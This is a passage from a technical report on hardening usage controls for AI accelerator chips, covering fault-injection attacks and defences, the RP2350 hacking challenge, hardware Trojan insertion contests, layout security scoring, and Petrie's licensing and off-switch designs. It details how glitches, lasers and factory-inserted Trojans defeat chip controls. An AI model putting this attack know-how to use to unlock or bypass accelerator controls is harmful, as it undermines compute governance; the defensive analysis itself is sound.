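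Vogel's code change *[aes] Use sparse encodings for FSMs, trigger alert for invalid states* applies this method to OpenTitan's encryption unit, where the codes for any two states differ in at least three bits. If the unit enters an invalid state, it raises an alert and locks until it is reset. OpenTitan's key manager responds to a fault by overwriting its keys with random data and disabling itself, as Chen describes in *[keymgr] Continued security hardening*.

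The encoding gives less protection if one laser spot covers all the bits. *SPARSE* (Choudhury, Tajik and Forte, 2021) therefore includes register positions in its measure of a state machine's vulnerability. The newer TRANSPOSE software chooses bit patterns and register positions together, and accounts for an attacker with several lasers. It saves area by protecting the transitions that matter most, such as the one from "checking" to "unlocked". In tests on five control circuits, it was more secure than earlier methods and had lower overhead.

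Ordinary chip-design software can remove these protections. OpenTitan warns that it may delete a redundant copy as unnecessary, or take a value and its inverse from the same register instead of storing them separately. Engineers have to mark these cells so that the software doesn't change them, and an evaluator should check that they are still in the final layout.

The chip can also repeat a check after a random delay, so that the attacker has to cause several faults without knowing exactly when. But if all the repetitions set the same final bit, the attacker can target that bit instead. OpenTitan recommends tying the cryptographic result to the action it permits, though it says this may be very difficult or impossible. For a licence check, the result could help to produce a key that decrypts the accelerator's firmware. If a fault then made the chip accept an invalid licence, the chip would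 still lack the right key. Petrie's off-switch also avoids a single final bit, by using thousands of separate licence checks on one chip.

### A public test of these defences

In August 2024, the British computer maker Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. When its security features are enabled, it runs only signed firmware. Its defences include glitch detectors that halt the chip and a coprocessor that adds redundancy and random delays.

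Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the RP2350 chip's permanent memory within a month. Nobody succeeded, so it extended the deadline to the end of the year and doubled the prize. It then received four valid entries, according to its *Security through transparency*. Hextree, a team the company had hired to evaluate the defences, found another weakness. The company released a revised chip, the A4, in 2025, and its *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* lists the changes.

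| Method | Outcome | Change in the A4 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of power to the permanent memory | The chip started with debugging enabled | New circuitry around the memory |
| Voltage glitch | The chip ran unsigned code | New start-up code |
| Laser pulse through the back | The signature check accepted unsigned code | New start-up code |
| Electromagnetic pulses (Hextree) | Locked memory became readable | New start-up code |
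| Focused ion beam | Researchers read stored bits in combined pairs | None, but the company promised advice on storing secrets more safely |

Hextree found that the glitch detectors, even at their most sensitive setting, missed enough voltage glitches to make an attack feasible with some effort. Localised electromagnetic pulses didn't trigger the detectors. The random delays were less useful than they seemed, because an attacker could measure them from outside the chip.

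Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work, how hard it is to cause several faults when the timing is uncertain, and how much a laser attack costs. This is a problem for other chips too, because redundancy and repeated checks both rely on multiple faults being hard to cause. He and colleagues also now look too optimistic in arguing that existing sensors will stop most laser attacks because lasers are expensive and complicated to use. One of the winners built a laser system on a limited budget.

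If the challenge had ended after a month, as planned, the chip would have appeared to pass. A buyer should therefore ask how long the testers had, including in Intel's case, where the published account doesn't give the length of testing. The RP2350 is also much simpler and cheaper than an accelerator, so the results are better evidence about the kinds of defence it uses than about the cost of attacking an AI chip.

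The A4 changed only the chip's metal layers, which also hold the start-up code. Raspberry Pi withdrew its remaining stock of the original version, but had already sold more than half a million boards in the RP2350's first year. An accelerator maker could correct a usage control in the same way, but chips already sold would still have the fault, and an owner who wanted to avoid the control would have a strong reason to keep them. In November 2026, *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) reported another successful laser attack on the RP2350, which re-enabled secure debugging.

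### Finding weaknesses before manufacture

OpenTitan shows how a designer can catch some of these mistakes earlier. Its main processor has a second copy that runs the same program, and a circuit compares the two. lowRISC, the non-profit company that maintains the project, reports that formal analysis found a weakness in this arrangement and that the team fixed it before manufacture. The analysis looks for faults that could change a circuit's output without setting off an alarm. Simulation then tests whether software running on the chip would make those faults exploitable.

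This is much cheaper than correcting a finished chip, but it can only test the faults the engineers include in their model. Testing on a reprogrammable chip wouldn't reliably reveal the others. lowRISC doesn't run fault tests on such chips because the physical effects don't carry over reliably to the final product. The same objection applies to the sensor array in *Programmable RO (PRO)*.

lowRISC's commercial partners test the manufactured chips. It says their results helped to confirm the defences against attackers who infer keys from power consumption, but gives no comparable result for faults. A vendor that bases a usage control on OpenTitan should therefore supply fault tests of its own silicon.

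### An attacker with many chips and unlimited attempts

Most of these defences were developed for devices such as smart cards, where the attacker has a single stolen chip. An accelerator's owner may have thousands of chips and can ruin some while developing an attack. Developing the attack adds to the fixed cost *F* in the earlier cost inequality. The cost per chip *c* may be low for a voltage glitch, which only requires changes to the circuit board, but is higher for a laser, which requires access to the silicon.

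The owner can also choose the temperature and supply voltage, and hold a chip at the edge of its permitted range for months, so a detection rate measured at room temperature is not enough. He et al. checked that their monitor operates from −40 to 125 °C and from 0.5 to 1.4 volts. A buyer should ask for glitch tests across the accelerator's full permitted range. Intel's detector also won't respond if the voltage and clock frequency rise together, a known gap that a separate voltage monitor would cover.

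Unlimited attempts make even a very unreliable attack worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in 100,000 unlocks the chip and the attacker can make one attempt a second. The attack then takes 28 hours on average. If the attacker needs two independent faults in the same attempt, each with the same odds, the average rises to more than 300 years. But the two faults may not be independent, since a single disturbance can cause both.

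The chip can limit the number of attempts by counting alarms and locking permanently after *k* of them. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds without an alarm, and *a* the chance that it sets one off. The chance of unlocking a chip before it locks for good is

*P* = 1 − (*a* / (*a* + *s*))<sup>*k*</sup>

If *s* is 1 in 100,000, *a* is 90% and *k* is 10, then *P* is about 1 in 9,000, and the attacker would ruin thousands of accelerators for each one unlocked. If the detector caught only 1% of attempts, *P* would be about 1 in 100. Even a mediocre detector is therefore valuable if the chip keeps a record of alarms across restarts. Without that record, a good detector may only delay an attacker who can keep restarting the chip. Frequent licence checks also help, because the attacker has to succeed again at each one.

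The count has to survive a loss of power, or the attacker could clear it by switching the chip off. The chip should record each attempt before it begins the check, and remove the record only if the check finishes without a problem. One-way memory has too few spare bits for this, so the chip needs rewritable non-volatile memory. The count must also be protected from tampering, like the other assets that need it.

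Permanent locking could disable honest owners' chips if false alarms are common. At one false alarm per chip every ten years, or nearly three a day in a cluster of 10,000, an honest owner's chip would almost never reach ten alarms. But this assumes that false alarms are independent. A fault in a data centre's power supply could set off thousands of detectors together, and do so again the next day. The licence issuer could clear the counts with a signed message, but attackers could then target the signature check too.

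Laboratory tests can't establish that false alarms are rare enough. If a group of chips runs for *n* chip-years without a false alarm, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* per chip per year. Showing that a chip averages at most one false alarm in ten years therefore takes 30 chip-years without any, and showing that a cluster of 10,000 chips averages at most one a year takes 30,000. The manufacturer could collect this evidence by first selling accelerators whose detectors record alarms but don't act on them.

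## Leaving no room for added circuits, and combining the measures in one design

The defences described so far protect a finished chip from whoever has it. They don't help against a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit already in the chip when it leaves the factory. For example, a Trojan next to the licence check could force the result to "valid" whenever the chip receives a particular sequence of data. The chip would pass ordinary tests, and any owner who knew the sequence could unlock it with software.

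### Who could add a circuit

The buyer of a finished chip can't add a Trojan, because new transistors have to be made in a factory. Most layout defences assume an attacker at the factory or at the mask shop, which makes the factory's master patterns. This attacker has the complete layout and knows the manufacturing process in detail.

A smuggler is unlikely to have this access, but a state might own the factory or have an agent in it. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, as Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues point out in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*. Designers therefore have to send their layouts to one of these companies, whether or not they trust everyone who works there.

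Layout defences can't stop a Trojan that is already in the design, since the layout software places and wires it like any other circuit. *TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes that the designers are trustworthy. This assumption is weakest for treaties, because a country whose companies design the accelerators could include a secret bypass for its own use or a secret off-switch to use against its rivals.

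The research also concentrates on Trojans that add logic. A factory could instead remove or alter existing logic. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues consider this attack less versatile but useful for things like disabling a circuit, which may be all an attacker wants to do to a usage control. A simple alteration would be permanent, so the manufacturer could detect it by checking that sample chips refuse to run without a licence. A chip with a Trojan that waits for a trigger would pass this check, so such Trojans are the more serious threat.

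### What a Trojan needs from a layout

Logic cells are placed in rows divided into narrow slots called placement sites. A Trojan needs empty sites for its cells. It also needs free routing tracks, the lanes where wires can run, to connect its cells to each other and to its target. It needs timing slack, the spare time in each clock cycle, because an extra gate delays the signal it is attached to.

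For the 2022 layout-security contest, Knechtel and colleagues defined a vulnerable region as 20 or more adjacent empty sites, in any shape. Filler cells, which do no computing, and working cells that aren't connected to anything also count as empty, because an attacker could delete them without affecting the chip.

A region counts only if it is close enough to an asset. The contest software calculates how much delay one extra gate would add, and then how far away the gate could be before the chip missed its timing. This rule suits encryption units, which run close to their speed limit. But a licence check may run on a slow clock with plenty of timing slack, so a Trojan could sit much further away. The designer of a usage control should therefore look for empty space in a much larger area than the contest did.

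The figure of 20 comes from A2, a very small Trojan described in 2016. *Security Closure of IC Layouts Against Hardware Trojans* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls A2 a remarkable exception and says that other published Trojans need hundreds or thousands of sites. *SALSy*, by contrast, argues that 20 may be too lenient because small Trojans occupy only a few sites. An attacker can also split a Trojan across several small gaps that each pass the test. A specification should therefore limit the total number of empty sites near the assets as well as the size of each gap.

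### Filling the gaps with locked logic

Making the chip smaller removes some of the empty space, but gaps always remain because the wires need room. Designers often fill these gaps with buffers, which are gates that pass a signal along unchanged, but an attacker can delete many of them, just like filler cells. The best filling is logic that the chip can't work without.

Logic locking provides this by replacing ordinary gates with groups of gates whose behaviour depends on a secret key. For example, one group might act as an AND gate if its key bit is 0 and as a NAND gate, which gives the opposite output, if the bit is 1. The layout doesn't reveal which behaviour is correct. The chip doesn't work properly until a trusted party loads the key after manufacture.

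An attacker at the factory then has less room for a Trojan and more difficulty working out what it should do. If the attacker can't tell whether a 1 on a certain wire means "valid" or "not valid", forcing the wire to 1 might lock the chip instead of unlocking it.

The 2022 paper proposed a version called TroMUX, which TroLLoc extends. TroLLoc first locks every register that holds an asset. It then fills most of the remaining space by locking more cells, favouring those with time to spare and those whose signals rarely change. Trojans often use rarely changing signals as triggers because ordinary tests are unlikely to activate such triggers. Each locked cell also needs a register for its key bit, which uses up more of the empty space.

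Fangzhou Wang and colleagues tried this on the twelve designs from the 2022 contest. The protected layouts were 93.6% to 99.0% full, with about 90% fewer empty sites. Power rose by about 18% on average. Machine-learning software that tries to infer the key from the layout did little better than chance on most of the designs, whereas it had guessed 69% to 98% of the bits correctly on an earlier kind of locking.

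They also tried to insert nine real Trojans. The better of two versions of TroLLoc made insertion harder in eight cases. In six of these, inserting the Trojan caused so many layout errors that the attack looked impractical. Neither version prevented insertion altogether.

TroLLoc's threat model assumes that an attacker at the factory has no working chip to study because none exists yet. This is true only for the first batch, and a factory may make the same accelerator for a year or more. The correct key depends on the wiring, so every chip with the same layout has the same key. An attacker who extracted the key from an early chip could use it to plan a Trojan for later batches. The designer should protect the locking key as carefully as any other secret that many chips share, and change the locked circuits whenever the layout is revised.

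### What happened when experts tried to insert Trojans

The 2023 contest is the best test so far of whether a hardened layout keeps Trojans out. Four teams of 23 designers in total spent an estimated 3,240 hours protecting six encryption and hashing circuits. Three experts spent about 1,080 hours attacking them and built 36 Trojans that leaked data, caused errors or wasted power. The designs used ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, so they were closer to a modern accelerator than the previous year's.

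The defenders couldn't use filler cells, and every layout had to meet its timing requirements and obey the design rules, which are the factory's geometric limits, such as the minimum distance between two wires. A factory will usually refuse a layout that breaks these rules. About half of the 497 submissions were invalid.

The final score gave equal weight to design quality and security. The security part covered vulnerable regions, free routing tracks and the results of the attacks. A defence scored best if a Trojan didn't fit at all, and worst if it fitted without breaking any design rules or timing limits.

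Attackers often failed when they left the existing cells in place. When they could also rearrange the design, they fit every Trojan into every protected layout, although most of the results broke some rules. The winning team had removed every vulnerable region from CAST, one of the hardest circuits to defend, but the attackers still inserted a Trojan that leaks data from it without violating any design rules.

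After the contest, the attackers improved their software and tried again on the layouts of the top three teams. The table shows the best result for each of the 36 Trojans.

| Team | Place in contest | Clean insertions, contest software | Clean insertions, improved software | Average design-rule violations, improved software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1st | 0 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 8 |
| C | 2nd | 1 of 36 | 5 of 36 | 7 |
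| A | 3rd | 0 of 36 | 4 of 36 | 35 |

Once the attackers had improved their software, they inserted the most clean Trojans into the winning team's layouts. They inserted the fewest into the layouts of the third-placed team, which had filled them partly with locked logic, and those layouts left the most violations to repair. This fits the argument that attackers find it harder to remove logic that the chip needs, though one contest can't prove that the locking made the difference.

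An attacker would have to repair the remaining violations, perhaps by hand. Seven or eight violations don't seem like a serious obstacle to an experienced engineer, and each automated attempt took only tens of minutes. The experts had an advantage over a real attacker because the organisers told them which registers held assets and what the timing limits were. But they weren't allowed to repair violations by hand, whereas a real attacker could.

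These results count against relying on layout alone to exclude Trojans. A dense layout prevents the easiest insertions and makes the rest take longer, but someone still has to check the finished chips.

### Letting auditors look without helping attackers

An auditor can look for a Trojan added at the factory by photographing the layers of a finished chip under a microscope and comparing them with the design files. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four chips from different manufacturing generations, the most advanced at 28 nanometres. One team made small changes to stand in for Trojans, and the other looked for them. The comparison needs advanced laboratory equipment and qualified experts, and it gets harder as chip features shrink.

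A dense layout should make the auditor's work easier, because an attacker who finds no convenient gap has to move or remove existing cells to fit the Trojan in, and each change is another difference between the chip and its design files. The factory might add the Trojan to only part of the production run, so the auditor should choose the chips at random.

Buyers worry instead that the usage control is, or conceals, a remote kill switch. Comparing the chip with its design files doesn't settle this, because it shows only that the factory made what the designer drew. A buyer would also want to read the design and understand what each part does, but that would show a possible attacker which wires to target.

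Publishing the layout mainly lowers the fixed cost *F* in the earlier cost inequality. This does little harm if the attacker must still alter thousands of chips one at a time, but much more if a single secret would unlock all of them.

This is a good reason to choose protections that still work when the attacker knows about them, such as shields, well-separated copies of a circuit and error-detecting codes. Irregular shield routing and gates that disguise a signal from a laser lose much of their value once the layout is public. TroLLoc falls in between, since it is designed to work against an attacker who knows everything about the method except the key.

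Locking complicates auditing, because auditors need the key to confirm what a locked circuit does. If the auditors come from the country that makes the chips, giving them the key undoes the protection against their own factory. Under a treaty, that country should not receive the key until it has finished making the chips. If it insists on seeing the key earlier, the designer could leave out the locking and rely more on comparing finished chips with their design files.

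Even a very open design may not satisfy a suspicious buyer. The manufacturer could publish the small block that contains the usage control, but would probably keep the rest of the accelerator secret for commercial reasons. The buyer could then check that the block does what the manufacturer says, but could not rule out a second switch elsewhere on the chip.

### Scoring several protections at once

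All these measures compete for space in the same layout. A wire that covers a key may take the track that another signal needs, and moving a cell to close a gap may expose something else. Security closure means repairing a layout until it meets its security targets as well as its targets for timing, power and area.

*DEFending Integrated Circuit Layouts* (Bhandari, Gopinath and colleagues, 2023) describes DEFense, a set of programs that repeatedly finds the weak cells and wires, directs the design software to rearrange them, and measures the layout again. It covers Trojans, probing and crosstalk attacks, in which a factory deliberately makes one wire disturb another.

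To compare such methods, researchers mostly use the score from the 2022 contest, which covered Trojans and attacks from the front of the chip. Lower is better. The score multiplies design quality by the average of two security measures, one for Trojans and one for exposure to probing and faults:

Score = *Q* × (*T* + *E*) / 2

The three parts are

*Q* = 0.1 × power + 0.3 × timing + 0.3 × area + 0.3 × design-rule violations

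*T* = 0.6 × empty sites in vulnerable regions + 0.4 × free routing tracks there

*E* = 0.5 × exposed area of sensitive cells + 0.5 × exposed area of sensitive wires

Each quantity is divided by its value in the organisers' original layout, so 0.8 means 20% less than in the original. Timing and design-rule violations are exceptions, because a layout with no problems gets 0 for both.

Papers apply this formula differently, so their scores may not be comparable. Knechtel and colleagues multiply *T* by *E* instead of averaging them, so a layout with no vulnerable regions would get a perfect score even if all its wires were exposed. The scores in *SALSy* match the average only if every quantity within *Q*, *T* and *E* has equal weight.

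The contest also showed that a score can mislead. Several teams realised they could get perfect security scores by drawing one large plate of metal over the whole design. The plate broke the design rules, but this didn't affect the final score because the formula multiplies the penalty by the security score, and a perfect security score is zero. Four teams tied with perfect scores. *SALSy*, by one of those four teams, says that the plate has no practical merit. An attacker could make a hole in it without damaging anything the chip needs.

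In the following year's contest, the organisers limited how much metal each layer could contain, partly to discourage simple shields of this kind, according to *Benchmarking Advanced Security Closure of Physical Layouts* (Eslami, Knechtel and colleagues, 2023).

### One design flow, step by step

*A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure*, by Mohammad Eslami and colleagues, uses the averaged score but accepts no design-rule violations. The flow runs inside commercial place-and-route software and uses the same settings for every design.

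1. **Make an efficient layout.** The software shrinks the design to the smallest area that still meets its timing and design rules, and then reduces power. This already removes most of the empty space.
2. **Nudge cells into the gaps.** The software finds every run of 20 or more empty sites. It takes the cells nearest the corners of each gap and moves them sideways by one site, towards the middle of the gap. It then measures again and repeats.
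3. **Push cells between rows.** If several rounds of nudging bring no improvement, the software moves cells up or down by one row. This can briefly create more empty space, but it lets the next round of nudges succeed.
4. **Push sensitive wires down.** The software ranks the sensitive nets by how much of their area is exposed, and redraws the worst ones on lower metal layers. It does a few at a time and stops when exposure no longer falls.
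5. **Widen the wires above.** Starting at the top layer, the software makes ordinary wires wider so that they cover more of what lies beneath. It continues until a design rule breaks, and then goes back to the last layout that had no violations.

Eslami and colleagues tested the flow on the twelve contest designs. After the first step, each design had between 1 and 15 vulnerable regions, and the nudges and pushes removed all of them. The hardest case, an encryption circuit called SPARX, had five regions with 379 empty sites in total, and the software removed these regions by moving only 58 cells.

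The final exposure scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 and averaged about 0.78, so more than three quarters of the original exposure typically remained. Much of the improvement came from making the layout denser in the first step. For CAST, the last two steps, pushing wires down and widening others, reduced the score only from 0.806 to 0.800. They worked much better on the AES encryption designs, which have ten metal layers instead of six, and reduced one design's score from 0.79 to 0.59.

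The security steps worsened the design-quality score *Q* by at most 0.64%, and some designs improved slightly. The layouts were 9% smaller on average than those of the contest winner and used about 3% less power.

The result for Trojans is weaker than it looks, because nudging cells only divides one large gap into several small ones, and an attacker at the factory could move the cells back. *SALSy*, which Eslami co-wrote two years earlier, gave this as a reason to avoid the technique on a real chip, saying it seemed "a useless effort" in a realistic scenario. The newer paper criticises a rival method, ASSURER, for the same weakness but lists no notable limitations for its own method. The attacks on CAST in the 2023 contest suggest that the earlier objection was right.

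Another limitation is that the covering wires are ordinary wires, with no comparator to check that they are intact, so cutting one triggers no alarm. The cut may stop the chip from working, but it may affect only a function the attacker doesn't need. The flow is therefore a useful addition to the monitored shields described earlier, but can't replace them.

### What the methods cost in power

Several other methods fill gaps with extra cells, which use power. The table compares the reported costs.

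| Method | Extra power | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| ASSURER | 2% to 14% | Total power |
| GDSII-Guard | Up to 18% | Worst of the tested designs |
| SALSy | 1.7% to 15.9% | Leakage, the power a circuit draws while idle |
| SALSy | 0.8% to 2.0% | Power while computing |
| TroLLoc | About 18% | Total power, average |
| Zero-overhead flow | About 0.2% | Total power of the largest test design |

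The figures for ASSURER and GDSII-Guard come from *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure*, which presents a competing method. According to that paper, GDSII-Guard also leaves some vulnerable regions, fails to meet timing and doesn't cover probing. The paper gives a maximum of 18.8% for SALSy's leakage, while the SALSy paper gives 15.9%, so a buyer should check these numbers in the original papers.

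SALSy's figures are the most reliable because they come from real chips. The test chip measured one square millimetre and was made in a commercial 65-nanometre process. It held ordinary and protected versions of four encryption circuits, with separate power supplies so that each could be measured alone. SALSy's designers tested 20 of the chips, and all four protected circuits worked. Two had no vulnerable regions left, and the other two had over 90% fewer than before. Exposure scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.82.

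The test, which the paper describes as validation in silicon, shows that a factory can make the protected layouts and that the circuits work and use only slightly more power. Nobody attacked the chips, so the test doesn't show how well they resist a probe or a laser.

The method for protecting a usage control should not be chosen on power, because the control occupies so small a part of an accelerator that an 18% increase in its power would be hard to notice. It would make sense to fill the control block with locked logic or other essential circuits, and to save nudging, which adds less power, for the rest of the chip.

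### How far this is from an accelerator

The twelve test designs use a 45-nanometre academic library, which is simpler than the libraries factories supply to customers. When SALSy's designers moved from an academic library to a commercial one, they had to drop or replace three of their eight contest techniques. They also found it very difficult to fill more than 90% of the layout.

Dense layouts also seem harder to achieve with modern design rules. The zero-overhead flow filled between 94% and 98% of each layout at 45 nanometres. In the 7-nanometre contest, the fullest version of each design was between 88% and 95% full, and the teams had to fix the last design-rule violations by hand. The designs differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that results at 45 nanometres are too optimistic for an accelerator.

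The largest design used to test the zero-overhead flow had 360,000 cells and contained 64 copies of a small processor, one of which needed protection. The flow removed every vulnerable region in 76 rounds. Even at ten transistors per cell, this design has under 4 million transistors, while an accelerator has tens of billions. Eslami and colleagues conclude that the flow would work on designs with hundreds of millions of cells, because each change affects only a small area. This is plausible for the nudges, but the researchers haven't shown it.

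The difference in size matters less if only the control block needs this treatment, since a licence check with its cryptography might be no larger than the test designs. The designer would still have to check the block's edges, because vulnerable regions in the 64-processor design appeared along the boundary between the protected processor and its neighbours, where separately arranged blocks meet. On an accelerator, a different team may be responsible for the neighbouring blocks and have no reason to fill gaps along the boundary.

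The signal that enables the accelerator has to leave the control block. A Trojan anywhere along its path could override the block's decision, even if the block itself has no room for added circuits. The whole path therefore needs the same protection, or the accelerator needs many separate checks, as in Petrie's off-switch.

### Why a better score doesn't give the cost of an attack

A design can have a low combined score and still be almost as exposed to probing as the original. One of the AES designs had a final score of 0.19, which could be misread as an 81% reduction in risk, but its exposure score was 0.95, only about 5% below the original's. The final score is low because the layout has no vulnerable regions (*T* = 0) and good design quality (*Q* = 0.40), which gives 0.40 × (0 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.19. A specification should set a separate limit for each threat, so that a smaller chip can't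 make up for an exposed key.

The scores are also relative to the organisers' original layouts, some of which were only half full, so a large improvement on a poor layout may still leave an easy target.

Other measures have the same problem. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) describes ICAS, a program that counts the ways to fit particular Trojans into a layout. That count is closer to what an attacker cares about than the number of empty sites. But ICAS's designers say only that, in their experience, lower scores go with more effort for the attacker, and they don't convert the scores into hours or money.

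A Trojan costs the attacker almost nothing per chip, so nearly all of the expense is the fixed cost *F*, which includes getting access to the layout, fitting the Trojan in and avoiding discovery. The 2023 contest gives some idea of the work needed to fit the Trojan in. The attackers spent 1,080 hours, roughly half a working year for one person, which a state could easily afford.

Time may be a bigger obstacle to an attacker than money. Factories work to tight schedules, and Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues note that an employee who takes unusually long over a layout may make coworkers suspicious. If a hardened layout turns an hour's work into three weeks of work, the attacker might miss the chance to alter the masks. The most useful evidence a vendor could provide is therefore a timed trial in which independent experts try to insert Trojans into the actual control block and are allowed to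 move cells and make repairs by hand. The buyer could then compare the time the experts needed with the time the mask shop and factory have the layout before production begins.

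## Applying the measures to published designs for usage controls

How much the layout measures help depends on the design of the usage control. In firmware licensing, the accelerator's existing security processor checks the licence. In the embedded off-switch, thousands of small circuits across the chip each do their own check. In the flexHEG proposal, one new processor monitors the accelerator and can restrict it. James Petrie contributed to all three designs, so they share many assumptions about the attacker, but a layout designer would have to protect very different things in each.

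### Firmware licensing on an existing root of trust

After secure boot, Petrie's firmware design carries out the offline licensing described earlier, using a meter that counts clock cycles. The check relies on the regulator's public key, the key for checking firmware signatures, the records of used licences and of the oldest permitted firmware, the chip's identity number, the meter, and the signal that halts the chip. All of these need integrity, but none is secret. Petrie would also like chips to send signed proof that their owners have installed the new firmware and aren't stockpiling licences. That requires a private key on the chip, which must be kept secret. Blackwell GPUs already have such a key. Nvidia says it is fused into the chip at the factory and never exposed to software or firmware, but that doesn't establish whether someone with a probe could read it.

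A root of trust is small, so shielding it should be cheap. On the H100, however, it sits outside the accelerator. Nvidia's product brief, which Petrie quotes, describes a separate device, the CEC, that checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU may start. Changing the accelerator's layout would not protect the CEC or its connection to the GPU.

On a future accelerator, the designer could move the checks onto the main chip. According to Petrie and Aarne, each Nvidia GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 small processors for jobs such as security and chip management, and some of these have access to everything on the GPU. If the licence check ran on one of these processors, the designer could protect it with the defences described so far: monitored wires on the front and back, a separate voltage regulator and clock, and duplicate checks at least 100 micrometres apart. The wire carrying the signal that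 halts the accelerator would need protection along its whole length.

Even then, a single fault that makes secure boot accept unsigned firmware could defeat the whole design, because that firmware needn't contain a licence check. Petrie and Aarne call a voltage glitch during the signature check the most common physical attack on secure boot, and two of the successful attacks on Raspberry Pi's RP2350 made that chip run unsigned code. The designer should therefore protect secure boot first and the licence check second.

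Petrie suggests using several meters and comparing their readings. If the readings differ, the chip would cancel the rest of the current licence. This works only if the layout keeps the meters apart and gives each its own input, because meters that share a wire will still give matching readings when that wire is faulty or has been tampered with.

The record of used licences limits how quickly a regulator can stop a chip. Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which is just under six days at 2 gigahertz. Running a chip non-stop for five years would take more than 300 such licences, and the chip also loses the rest of a licence whenever it powers down. If a chip has 100 spare bits of one-way memory and uses one for each licence, every licence has to last more than 18 days to cover the same five years, so the owner could keep using the chip for that long after the regulator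 stopped issuing new ones. Instead, the chip could ask for permission each time it starts and include a random number in the request so that an old answer can't be reused. The layout would then have to protect the random number generator instead of the memory.

This design is worth considering because it could be used on existing chips, which layout can't protect. Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version about six, and that both new and existing chips could have it within a year. Governments could require owners to install the update, or make it a condition of buying more chips. Petrie accepts that, without further hardware changes, physical attacks could defeat the design, though perhaps not reliably on thousands of chips. Later chips with better protection could use the same licences, so a regulator could set up the licensing system now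 without waiting for them.

### Thousands of small off-switches

In Petrie's off-switch, each security block controls a small but essential part of the accelerator, such as an adder or a switch that sends data left or right. The block generates a random number, called a challenge, and the owner passes it to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs a licence for that challenge. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the logic it controls.

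The allowance also starts at zero whenever the power comes on, so a chip that gets no licences soon stops.

A challenge is 128 bits long, so repeats are extremely unlikely. If a million chips each have 10,000 blocks, and every block uses two licences a day for five years, the authoriser issues about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new challenge matches any earlier one is then about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

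The assets in each block are the public key, the random number generator, the signature checker, the allowance and the signal that stops the working logic. Again, they all need integrity but not secrecy. The public key is part of the chip's wiring, so nobody can load a different one after manufacture.

The blocks take up little space. Petrie cites a circuit that checks signatures with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the calculation is

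10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million / 80 billion = 0.5%

This figure is a share of the transistors, and it equals the share of the area only if the blocks are as densely packed as the rest of the chip.

Ansari thinks that 40,000 transistors is a tight budget once the designer adds glitch detectors and protection against attackers who infer keys from power consumption. The second protection matters less than Ansari suggests, because the main block has no secret key to infer. Protection against faults is still necessary, but even if it tripled the size of each block, the blocks together would make up only 1.5% of the chip's transistors.

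Placing the blocks may be a bigger problem than the area they take up. Petrie expects thousands of them to complicate the physical design, and suggests putting them where signals have time to spare so that they don't slow the chip. Hardware Trojans also need this spare time, as the previous section explained. The designer would have to fill the gaps around every block and check each one.

### How much the number of blocks helps

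Petrie's argument that there is no secret to extract is sound for the main block, because nothing an attacker reads from one chip will produce licences for another. The attacker instead has to change something on every chip.

Petrie also argues that the attacker must defeat thousands of blocks without damaging the chip. Suppose, with invented figures, that disabling one block leaves the chip undamaged 99.9% of the time, and that the attacker has to disable all 10,000 blocks. If the attempts are independent, the chance of an undamaged chip is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000. If one action with the same risk disabled every block at once, the chance would be 99.9%.

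Having many blocks helps only to the extent that they fail separately. Ion-beam edits and laser pulses are local, but a voltage glitch can disturb every block that shares a power supply. Petrie proposes making the blocks do their checks at random times and adding detectors that reset the allowance after a glitch. The designer can also give groups of blocks separate branches of the power network. None of these measures helps if the block's logic contains a mistake, because every copy will contain it.

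In the earlier cost inequality, adding blocks therefore raises the cost per chip *c* only for attacks that go block by block.

It is also unclear how many blocks an attacker would have to defeat. Petrie says every block in one place and the majority in another. The answer depends on what the blocks control. Manufacturers often sell accelerators with a few faulty units switched off, so a chip can be useful without all of its parts. Blocks that control shared functions, such as routing data across the chip, should therefore be more valuable than blocks that each control one arithmetic unit. Petrie recommends auditing the layout to make sure that several blocks guard every path for computing or moving data. A buyer should ask for the results of that audit, because without them a count of 10,000 blocks is weak evidence that the chip is hard to attack.

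More blocks also make a malfunction more likely for an honest owner. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of jamming per year, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have a block jam each year. Petrie expects the usual checks on circuit designs to keep such flaws under control, as they do for the many other ready-made blocks on a chip.

The challenges also have to leave the data centre, and some operators of isolated data centres may not want anything to leave. Firmware licences mostly avoid this problem. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 challenges of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes per chip. That is still small, though an operator worried about leaks would have to trust that the challenges really are random.

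### Whether tools can reach the blocks

Petrie places security transistors beside working ones, which should make edits riskier. But this conflicts with the frontside shields described earlier, which work best over one compact area. Ansari notes that the security blocks are exposed and spread across the chip, with no single boundary to defend. Shielding each block from the front would use up wiring space across the chip, and protecting them all from behind would mean covering the whole back of the chip and removing all its heat through the cover.

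Placing the blocks next to working logic also does little against fault injection, because a fault can change a signal without removing anything. The blocks therefore need some protection of their own. Petrie suggests giving each block several copies of its allowance counter, so that a single edit isn't enough, and putting some blocks where they are harder to reach, such as in the logic layer of a memory stack.

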